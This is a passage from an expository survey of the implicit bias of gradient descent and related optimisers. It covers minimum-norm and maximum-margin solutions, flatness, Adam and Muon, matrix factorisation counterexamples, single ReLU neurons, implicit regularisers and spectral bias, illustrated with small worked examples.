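Musat also asked whether random weights in these looped networks would produce something like Solomonoff's prior, and gave a partial negative answer. Suppose the networks grow without limit and their weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. Assigning probabilities directly, so that they fall exponentially with N(f),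 also fails. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and because of the logarithm in the theorem, the probabilities shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. Musat leaves open whether random networks with ever more nonzero weights could still give a usable prior over programs.

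## Which solution gradient descent reaches

Musat's theorem does not establish whether training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Gradient descent does find them in linear regression with more weights than examples, if it starts from zero. The loss does not penalize large weights, so this preference for small weights comes entirely from the training procedure. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias.

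### The fitting solution nearest the start

Let the hypothesis be x → w·x, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and let the loss be ½Σ(w·xₙ − yₙ)² over the training examples. With fewer examples than weights there are usually infinitely many interpolating solutions, meaning weight vectors that fit every example exactly. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain which one gradient descent reaches. The argument runs:

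1. The gradient is Σ(w·xₙ − yₙ)xₙ, so every step adds some multiple of each training input to w.
2. If w starts at zero, it is therefore always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the solution ŵ that it converges to.
3. Any other interpolating solution has the form ŵ + v. Since both fit the data, v·xₙ = 0 for every n. So v is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to ŵ.
4. By Pythagoras, |ŵ + v|² = |ŵ|² + |v|². Every other solution is therefore longer than ŵ.

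The same argument shows that gradient descent from any other starting point w₀ reaches the interpolating solution nearest to w₀. The step size and the choice of random batches don't affect which solution it reaches, as long as the process converges. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't affect it either if the start is zero.

This learner is order-based. For a fixed starting point w₀, it ranks linear functions by the distance of their weights from w₀ and returns the first one that fits the data. Two functions can be equally far from w₀, but only one fitting function is closest, because the interpolating solutions form a flat set with a single point nearest w₀. This description relies on the model being linear in its weights, and a similar one is much harder to find when the model multiplies weight matrices together.

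It also relies on the method being gradient descent. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Steepest coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest slope. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 2) and output 5, so that a solution has to satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

At (0, 0) the gradient is (−5, −10). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and continues towards (1, 2), halving the error at each step. Sign descent with very small steps keeps the two weights equal until both reach 5/3. Coordinate descent changes only w₂, because the error's slope along w₂ is always twice that along w₁, and stops at (0, 2.5).

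| Method | Solution from zero | Sum of squares | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Output for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The data are the same in each row, but the predictions for a new input differ. If all three methods start from (5, 0), the equation already holds and the gradient is zero, so none of them moves. They then all output 5 for the input (1, 0).

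Each method in the table finds the solution that is smallest by its own measure. All three are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. They measure size by Euclidean length, by the largest coordinate, or by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. But Gunasekar and colleagues show that, with squared loss, steepest descent does not always find the smallest solution in its own norm (its measure of size). In a problem with three weights and two equations, and a norm between the Euclidean length and the sum of absolute values, the endpoint depended on the step size and was not the smallest solution even with infinitesimal steps. Coordinate descent can also miss the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values when there are several training examples.

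### Maximum margins

In classification, gradient descent usually has no endpoint. Let the labels be y = 1 and y = −1, and let the prediction be the sign of w·x. The usual logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gets every label right, then doubling such a w lowers the loss further. No finite w minimizes the loss, so the weights grow without bound, but the predictions depend only on the direction of w.

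Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. The margin of w is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example, or min yₙw·xₙ / |w|. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yₙŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t. For almost every dataset ρ(t) stays bounded. The theorem requires separable data, a smooth decreasing loss whose tail falls off exponentially, and a step size below a limit that depends on the data. The starting point can be anywhere.

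The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the exponential loss e^(−y w·x):

1. The negative gradient is a sum of the vectors yₙxₙ with positive coefficients. Every separator has a positive product with each of these vectors, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. Gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.
2. Suppose the direction of w settles on some u. The coefficient of example n is then roughly e^(−|w| yₙu·xₙ). As |w| grows, the examples nearest the boundary have by far the largest coefficients.
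3. Later steps are therefore almost entirely combinations of these nearest examples, which are known as support vectors. The steps eventually outweigh the starting point, so u is also a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients.
4. That property is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin problem, which has only one solution.

The full proof also has to establish that the direction of w converges, which the sketch assumes. If the model adds a constant b (the intercept) to w·x, treating b as one more weight makes gradient descent minimise |w|² + b². The result is then not quite the standard maximum-margin separator, which leaves b unpenalised.

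The weights converge very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. Their distance from it shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. For example, if the only training example is (1, 2), with label 1, the maximum-margin direction is also (1, 2). Gradient descent starting from (5, 0), with exponential loss and a step size of 1, reaches about (7.1, 4.2) after a million steps. It takes about two trillion steps to reach (10, 10), where the loss is around 10⁻¹³ but the direction is still far from (1, 2).

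So although the starting point makes no difference in the limit, it can matter a great deal in any finite run. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, makes the same point about a class of simple networks, where the scale of the initial weights can determine which norm describes the solution if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰. Convergence is slow, but Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that the separator generalises well long before it converges, because it already has a large enough margin on most of the examples.

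Unlike the least-squares learner, the maximum-margin learner does not follow a fixed ranking of classifiers. Given the single example (1, 2) with label 1, it returns the classifier with direction (1, 2). Adding the example (1, 1) with the same label makes it switch to direction (1, 1), although the first classifier already labelled the new example correctly. Both classifiers fit both samples, so no fixed ranking could produce both choices. The margin depends on the sample, so a new example can change which classifier has the largest margin.

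### Regularisation paths and the tail of the loss

A designer could also reach the maximum margin with an explicit constraint. For each bound B, let w̄(B) be the weight vector with the lowest loss among those of length at most B. As B grows, these vectors form the regularisation path, which depends on the loss and the data but not on any training algorithm. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, proved that if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. The result covers linear classifiers with any convex, strictly decreasing loss that has no finite minimum on the data.

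The proof relies on the fact that, as long as the current weights are shorter than B, their loss is at least that of w̄(B), and no step can increase their distance from w̄(B). If the two paths had different limiting directions, gradient descent would at some point have to move away from some w̄(B) while the weights were still shorter than B, which is impossible.

The shared direction need not have a large margin. If one example is three times as far from the boundary as another, its relative influence on the gradient becomes negligible under the exponential loss as the weights grow. Under a loss such as 1/(1 + z), where z is y w·x, it keeps about a ninth of the nearer example's influence however large the weights become. A large cluster of distant points can then give the boundary a poor margin, as Ji and colleagues show on a small two-dimensional dataset. The maximum-margin result therefore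 depends on the loss as well as on gradient descent.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network without intercepts has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Its normalised margin is

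min yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) / |θ|^L,

where Φ is the network's output and θ the list of all its weights. The theorem applies once the loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero. For ReLU networks the proof covers gradient flow, the limit of infinitesimal steps; for ordinary steps it requires smoother units.

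The guarantee about the endpoint is weaker than in the linear case. Any limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum of the margin, but it may not be a maximum, just as a point where a curve has zero slope may not be a peak. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives simple networks for which gradient flow does not reach even a local maximum. This margin also depends on the size of the weights rather than on distances between inputs, and Vardi notes that it is unclear whether the known generalisation bounds based on it are tight enough to explain generalisation in practice. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally lack the scaling property.

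Lyu and Li measured how the margin grew in convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images.

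### Step size, noise and flat regions

Another account of implicit bias concerns the shape of the loss around a solution. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A common measure of sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

The step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Suppose the weights are a distance d from a minimum, in a direction with curvature λ. The slope there is λd, so the next step leaves them at d(1 − ηλ), where η is the step size. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step and the weights leave the region. A step size of 0.1, for example, rules out curvatures above 20. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts that sharpness tends to rise under full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η, a regime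 called the edge of stability. Larger steps therefore lead to flatter solutions, even though sharpness increases during training.

Random batches add noise to each step. This noise tends to be strongest in directions of high curvature, where it helps to push the weights out of sharp minima. But Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that stochastic gradient descent has no preference for flatness as such. They start from earlier findings that it approximately minimises

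L(θ) + (η/4) · E|g_B(θ)|²,

where L is the training loss and the second term averages the squared length of the gradient g_B over random batches B. Among solutions with equally low training loss, the second term favours those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. With full batches it is zero at every minimum, so the preference disappears.

Whether gradient noise favours flat regions depends on the data. Xu and colleagues worked out exactly which solutions it favours in deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels. If the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between them, the least variable solution is also the flattest, measured by the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the noise is uneven, training favours sharper solutions, which can be arbitrarily sharp if the imbalance is large enough. In experiments with four kinds of model,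 including transformers, more uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions.

Another problem is that flatness depends on the weights, not just on the hypothesis they compute. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out that multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number α and dividing those of the next by α leaves every output unchanged. Consider a network with one ReLU unit, w₂·max(0, w₁x), and one training example with input 1 and output 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example. Under the loss ½(output − 1)², the largest curvature at either setting is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first setting but not at the second, even though both compute the same function.

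Dinh and colleagues show that such rescaling can make any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the connected region of low loss around a minimum, every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero is infinitely flat. A partial answer is to judge each function by the flattest weight setting that produces it, a measure that rescaling cannot change.

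Flatness may not predict success on new data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that the relationship depends on the data and architecture. In some settings, the flattest solutions provably generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, and neither do algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise but the algorithms still do, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

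### Adam and Muon

Most large networks train with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of the slope for each weight and divides it by the slope's running root mean square. When the slope changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Muon, introduced in 2024 and since used to train DeepSeek-V4, works on whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to approximately 1, so weak directions in the gradient count as much as strong ones. In its ideal form without momentum, Muon is steepest descent with the size of an update measured by its largest singular value, or spectral norm.

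The pattern that failed under squared loss holds for classification. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that with a linear classifier, exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent in any norm reaches the maximum margin in that norm. If (1, 2) is again the only example, the limiting direction is (1, 2) for gradient descent, (1, 1) for sign descent and (0, 1) for coordinate descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extended this to networks with the scaling property, but again showed only that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions, which is weaker than reaching a true maximum.

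Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to momentum and to Adam and Muon themselves. They assume smooth units, a step size that shrinks over time and weights whose direction converges. Under these assumptions, Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight, and Muon favours one relative to the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. They also trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with normalised steps achieved the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest margins relative to the largest single weight. The same held for ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

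Small details of the implementation can change the limit. Muon divides the gradient matrix by its length plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. It then approximates its update by applying a polynomial to the result a fixed number of times, usually five. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with these two features Muon converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent when training a linear classifier on separable data. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the divisor is almost constant and the update is nearly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

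They illustrate this with one training example whose input is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, while ideal Muon makes them equal. With five iterations and no added constant, the first weight is between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, which maximises neither margin. With the constant, the ratio of the first weight to the second moves towards 2 as training continues.

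Adam has a similar constant, and a 2021 analysis by Wang and colleagues found that it leads a version of Adam to the Euclidean margin too. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training. Their theorem is probably the better guide if a run stops while the gradients are still far larger than the constant. But both results describe infinitely long runs, and a real run may be far from either limit.

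*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares convolutional networks trained on the same images with stochastic gradient descent and with Muon. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so a network could get the label right from either clue. On test images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the predictions of the network trained with stochastic gradient descent matched the handwritten digit more often than the pixel, while those of the network trained with Muon matched the pixel more often.

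When the pixel was dim, stochastic gradient descent reached higher accuracy than Muon on images that contained only a digit, but when the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest feature first, whereas Muon learns strong and weak features together. Concentrating on the strongest feature improves accuracy on these images if that feature is the digit, but reduces it if the pixel is stronger.

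In another experiment, a linear network had to translate four numbers from seven input codes to seven output channels through a shared hidden layer, after training on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent learned a mapping that also worked for the other 35 pairings, while an idealised form of Muon memorised the pairings it had seen and did poorly on the rest. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference with full Muon in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the transformer could also count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as in steps of 2, but it could not when trained with Muon. Both tasks are small and designed to reward learning a shared rule, and the researchers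 leave open how often this difference appears in large models.

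## Whether gradient descent's preference can be written as a regulariser

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as if the objective had included a small penalty on that norm. For neural networks, researchers have looked for a similar function R of the weights, such that whenever gradient descent converges to an interpolating solution, no other interpolating solution has a lower R.

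The claim has stronger and weaker versions. The exact version requires the solution to minimise R, while an approximate version lets the solution's value of R exceed the minimum by up to a fixed factor. R may be the same for all problems or depend on the data distribution. It cannot depend freely on the sample, because the claim would then be trivially true, as Vardi and Shamir (2020) note in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*.

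### Filling in a matrix

The standard test case is matrix completion, where we know some entries of a matrix, such as viewers' ratings of films, and want to predict the rest. Suppose we write the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁, which is a two-layer linear network, and train both factors by gradient descent on the squared error over the known entries. If the inner dimension is large enough, the product can be any matrix, so infinitely many products fit the known entries. The useful ones often have low rank, where the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a matrix of rank 1, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row.

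In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues conjectured that as the starting weights and step size shrink towards zero, gradient descent converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the data. Their experiments on 50 × 50 matrices supported this. They also proved it for cases where each known quantity is a sum of the matrix's entries multiplied by fixed coefficients, and the matrices of these coefficients commute (multiplying them in either order gives the same result).

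In the simplest such case, each weight of a linear model is a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and gradient descent adjusts the u's. The earlier training example required w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and gradient descent on w from zero reached (1, 2). Gradient descent on u from tiny equal values ends with w close to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of any nonnegative solution. The way a model represents its weights can therefore change which norm describes the result.

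In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) doubted that any single norm could describe gradient descent's preference. When they completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 from few entries, networks with three or four layers made much smaller errors than networks with two, although their extension of the proof for commuting matrices to networks of any depth suggests that depth makes no difference. At every depth, the solutions had a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the known entries. (Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, equal to e raised to the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum.) With many known entries, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank, so only experiments with few entries can distinguish the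 two preferences.

Arora and colleagues also explained why training favours low rank. In a network with N layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) times the slope of the loss in its direction. If the slopes are equal, a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 in a two-layer network, and about 460 times more slowly in a three-layer one. The large singular values can then fit the data before the small ones grow much.

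Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a matrix completion problem where a lower norm means a higher rank. The matrix is 2 × 2, with 1 in the top-right and bottom-left entries, 0 in the bottom-right, and a missing top-left entry, x.

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
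| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every norm, not just the nuclear one, grows without limit as x does. Yet from half of all random starts, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps can reduce the training error to zero only by sending x towards infinity. The proof uses the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

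1. Random starting weights give W a positive determinant with probability 1/2.
2. The determinant keeps its sign throughout training. To change sign, some singular value would have to pass through zero, and its speed vanishes as it gets there.
3. Suppose the two entries that should be 1 are already close to 1, and the bottom-right entry is δ. The determinant is then about xδ − 1, which is positive only if xδ is greater than about 1.
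4. As the training error falls, δ goes to zero, so x has to grow at least as fast as 1/δ.

Once the loss has fallen to one millionth, |δ| is at most about 0.0014, so x is at least about 700.

The weights in this example diverge, and the 2017 conjecture covers only cases with a limit. But the same problem can occur without divergence. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, and training starts with a positive determinant and fits the data, then x must be at least 100 and the nuclear norm at least 100.01, although x = 0.01 would give a nuclear norm of 2. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted the conjecture with a 4 × 4 example that meets its conditions. Training from infinitesimal weights reaches a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, while a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 400 also fits the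 data.

Li and colleagues propose describing the preference as a search procedure instead of a norm. Under some technical assumptions, training from tiny weights behaves like a search that first looks for a rank-1 matrix, allows rank 2 only if that fails to fit, and so on. Each stage may stop at a local minimum, so the result need not have the lowest possible rank. These results rule out norms as exact descriptions, but a penalty on something else, such as rank, could still work for matrices.

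### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir show that no function of the weights, whether or not it is a norm, can be the regulariser for a single ReLU neuron, x → max(0, w·x). They assume squared loss and infinitesimal steps from zero. If the neuron's output rose strictly with w·x, each label would fix the value of w·x, and training would find the interpolating solution nearest the starting weights, as in linear regression. But a ReLU outputs 0 whenever w·x is not positive, so a label of 0 does not fix the value of w·x.

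Their example has three training inputs: (3, −1, 0) with label 16, (4, 2, 0) with label 18, and (0, γ, γ) with label 0. The first two force the weights to be (5, −1, s) for some s. The third then requires s ≤ 1 for any positive γ. The samples with γ = 1, 2 and 5 therefore have the same interpolating solutions, but training ends with s at about −0.04, −0.11 and −0.21 respectively.

The difference arises early in training, when w₂ is positive. The output on the third input is then above its label of 0, so gradient descent lowers w₃. Later w₂ falls, and once w₂ + w₃ is negative, the neuron outputs 0 on that input and w₃ stops moving. A larger γ pushes w₃ further down before it stops.

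This learner prefers s = −0.04 to s = −0.21 when γ = 1, and the reverse when γ = 5. These two preferences form a cycle, so the learner fails the no-cycle test and no fixed ranking of hypotheses can describe its preferences.

A penalty with ties might still survive, because it could give both solutions the same value. Vardi and Shamir show that the ties would have to spread until the penalty was useless:

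1. With γ = 0, training ends at (5, −1, 0), and with γ = 1 it ends at about (5, −1, −0.04). Both points fit both samples, so R must be equal at the two.
2. Rotating all the inputs rotates the solution, and multiplying the labels by a positive number multiplies the solution by it. So for every nonzero w, R has the same value at w as at w plus any perpendicular vector about 0.8 per cent as long.
3. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point by such steps, so R can depend only on length.
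4. Each step makes the vector about 0.003 per cent longer without changing R. Enough steps reach any length. R also cannot fall as vectors get longer, because (5, −1, 0) minimises it along a whole line of longer solutions. R must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

The approximate version of the claim holds here. If training from zero converges to an interpolating solution, the final weight vector is at most twice as long as w\*, the shortest one that fits the data. Because a ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, no step of training increases the distance to w\*. That distance starts at |w\*|, so the final vector lies within |w\*| of w\* and is at most 2|w\*| long. In the example with γ = 5, the final vector is less than 0.1 per cent longer than w\*.

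The factor of 2 is harmless for some purposes. Standard bounds on the error of a single neuron depend on the length of its weights, and they remain useful if that length doubles. A learner that always returned the shortest fitting weights would be order-based and would satisfy the same bounds, so an ordering can be good enough for this problem even though gradient descent does not follow one. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a more exact comparison for high-dimensional data by characterising gradient descent's solution for one or two neurons and relating it to the smallest-norm solution.

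Adding an output weight v, so that the network computes v·max(0, w·x), introduces one preference that can be written as a function of the weights. Training keeps |w|² − v² constant, so if the weights start near zero, |w| and |v| end almost equal. Vardi and Shamir argue that no function of the weights can express any preference beyond this balance, although their proof assumes a property of the limit that they checked only by simulation. The balance does not by itself favour small weights or simple functions.

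### Penalties that may depend on the distribution

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, studied stochastic gradient descent when the loss f(w; z) on each example z is convex in the weights w, so every local minimum is global. After one pass through T examples, with a suitable step size, the expected loss of the averaged weights exceeds the best possible by at most a constant divided by √T. Minimising the training loss alone has no such guarantee when there are many parameters. The success of stochastic gradient descent must therefore depend on which low-loss solution it selects, and a hidden penalty is an obvious candidate for explaining that selection.

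To exclude degenerate cases, they call a penalty r admissible if its minimum is 0 (which only fixes the scale), it is not constant away from the starting point, and its value does not drop suddenly below r(w) near any point w. Without the last condition, one could choose a penalty that is 0 almost everywhere and 1 on a scattered set of points that the algorithm never reaches.

The first result concerns a single penalty used for all problems. For every admissible penalty, there is a convex problem on which stochastic gradient descent, given enough steps, returns weights that are a poor compromise between training loss and penalty, because some other point has no higher training loss and a penalty that is lower by a fixed amount.

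Two losses in the plane illustrate the construction, with training from (0, 0) by small steps. The first is half the squared distance to the line w₂ = 1, and gradient descent goes straight up to (0, 1). The second uses only the part of the line with w₁ ≥ 0, and measures distance from it in a skewed way, as the minimum over points on the half-line of

(a² + ab + b²)/2,

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical differences. Gradient descent now moves up and to the right, then straight up, and ends near (0.19, 1). Both endpoints have zero loss on both problems, so a fixed penalty would have to treat them as equal. Rotated and adjusted versions of this pair defeat every admissible penalty.

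The second set of results lets the penalty depend on the distribution but not on the sample. If the number of parameters is more than a tenth of the number of examples, there is a distribution for which every strongly convex penalty, such as squared length, fails to explain gradient descent's solution with probability at least 1/10. Examples from this distribution push many pairs of coordinates in one of two directions at random. Equally likely samples then lead to solutions that are far apart but have the same training loss, and a strongly convex penalty cannot be close to its minimum at both.

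Other penalties are harder to rule out because a weak enough penalty describes any algorithm. Dauber and colleagues therefore consider the competitors of the returned weights, meaning all weights with no higher training loss and no higher penalty. By their standard, a penalty explains generalisation only if an arbitrary choice among these competitors would be safe on every convex problem. The choice is unsafe if, for some convex problem, there is a probability of at least 1/10 that some competitor has zero training loss but an expected loss above a set threshold. They construct a distribution on which every penalty fails this standard with probability at least 1/10, even if the convex problem used to test the choice has a sample twice as large as the original.

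This standard is demanding because the problem on which a competitor fails need not be the one that produced the competitors. Dauber and colleagues chose it so that the explanation would rest on the penalty alone, not on other facts about the problem. Someone explaining success on one particular task could reasonably accept a weaker standard. The threshold in the theorem is also small, on the order of 10⁻⁵ for the usual step sizes. When examples far outnumber parameters, confining the weights to a ball is enough for generalisation. The researchers left open whether strongly convex penalties could describe stochastic gradient descent in that case.

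### Estimating a penalty from a trained network

None of these results stops a penalty from being a useful approximation on a given problem. One approach is to test a proposed penalty mathematically. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) develops necessary and sufficient conditions for a function to act as an implicit regulariser when every gradient is rescaled to the same length. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, instead fit a penalty to the results of training:

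1. Choose a family of penalties, such as λ|θ|² with λ unknown.
2. Treat the trained weights as a minimum of the loss plus the penalty. The two gradients must then cancel.
3. Compute both gradients at the trained weights and choose the λ that comes closest to cancelling them, by least squares. Each weight supplies one equation.

Suppose the trained weights are (2, −1) and the loss gradient there is (−0.4, 0.2). The gradient of λ|θ|² is (4λ, −2λ), so λ = 0.1 cancels the loss gradient exactly. If the loss gradient were (−0.4, −0.2), the best choice, λ = 0.06, would account for only 36 per cent of the loss gradient's squared length. A low percentage suggests that the family of regularisers may be wrong. A second version of the method compares every update in the training run with the one the loss alone would have produced.

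The first version cannot settle the claim about interpolating solutions. The squared loss has zero gradient at such a solution, so the estimated λ is zero regardless of why training reached that solution rather than another. The method measures influences that keep the weights away from a minimum of the loss, such as early stopping.

Rudoler and colleagues first trained deep ReLU networks with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. The method recovered intermediate penalties accurately but did less well with very weak or very strong ones. They also used the second version to estimate the penalty on large loss gradients that earlier theorists had derived from gradient descent's finite step size.

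For early stopping in linear regression, theory predicts a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades as training continues. With ten features, this penalty has 55 adjustable numbers, but one trained model supplies only ten equations. Combining ten models trained on different datasets made it possible to recover all 55. A single model was enough to fit only a simplified penalty, which differed from the theoretical one. Yet retraining with the simplified penalty, and without early stopping, gave exactly the original weights. Reproducing a trained model is therefore not enough to identify the penalty behind it, because different penalties can have the same gradient at those weights.

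The method worked less well for dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Theory for linear models links dropout to a penalty on squared weights that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues fitted the plain penalty λ|θ|² to networks trained on MNIST digits with different amounts of dropout. In narrow networks the estimated λ rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the penalty accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient. When they replaced dropout with the estimated penalty and retrained from the same starting weights, the new networks did not match the originals' test performance.

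## What networks learn first and which of several rules they keep

During training, a network computes many functions before it reaches its final one, and these tend to appear in a regular order. This order differs from a ranking of hypotheses, such as a regulariser provides, because a ranking is used to choose among functions that all fit the sample, whereas the early functions usually do not fit and are replaced later in training. A network might start with something close to a straight line on every problem and still end with a complicated curve. But the order can affect the final choice, because a rule that a network learns early may remove most of the error that would have made it learn another.

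### Fast and slow components

In a linearised network, the output changes in exact proportion to changes in the weights. Very wide networks come close to this when their weights barely move during training. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples (each output minus its label), and let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output changes with each weight. With squared loss and infinitesimal steps, the errors shrink as follows:

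1. Gradient descent changes the weights at the rate −Jᵀr, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
2. The outputs change at J times that rate, so the errors change at the rate −Kr, where K = JJᵀ. The entry of K for two examples is large when the same weights strongly affect both outputs. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel.
3. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples that K simply multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. K stays constant because the model is linear in its weights, so the error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), independently of the others.

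A pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 therefore needs a tenth of the training time of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1.

Suppose there are two training examples, and K has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The pattern in which both errors are equal has an eigenvalue of 3, and the pattern in which they are opposite has an eigenvalue of 1. If the labels are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the network fits the average label three times as fast as the difference between the labels. The output on the second example starts at its correct value of 0, rises to 0.19 because the second example resembles the first, and then returns to 0.

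The eigenvalues also determine how far the weights must move. Changing the outputs by c along a pattern with eigenvalue λ requires a weight change whose squared length is c²/λ. Gradient descent reaches the fitting solution nearest its start, so where the data allow several solutions, it favours functions built from the patterns it learns fastest. In a linearised network, the eigenvalues thus determine both the order in which patterns are learned and the ranking of the functions that fit the data. But if training continues long enough, the network fits every pattern with a positive eigenvalue, so the order matters only when training stops early.

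### From low frequencies to parity

ReLU networks are usually quickest to learn patterns that vary slowly across the inputs. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found a similar order in classification. Early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's performance. As the network learned more complex functions, it kept what it shared with the linear classifier.

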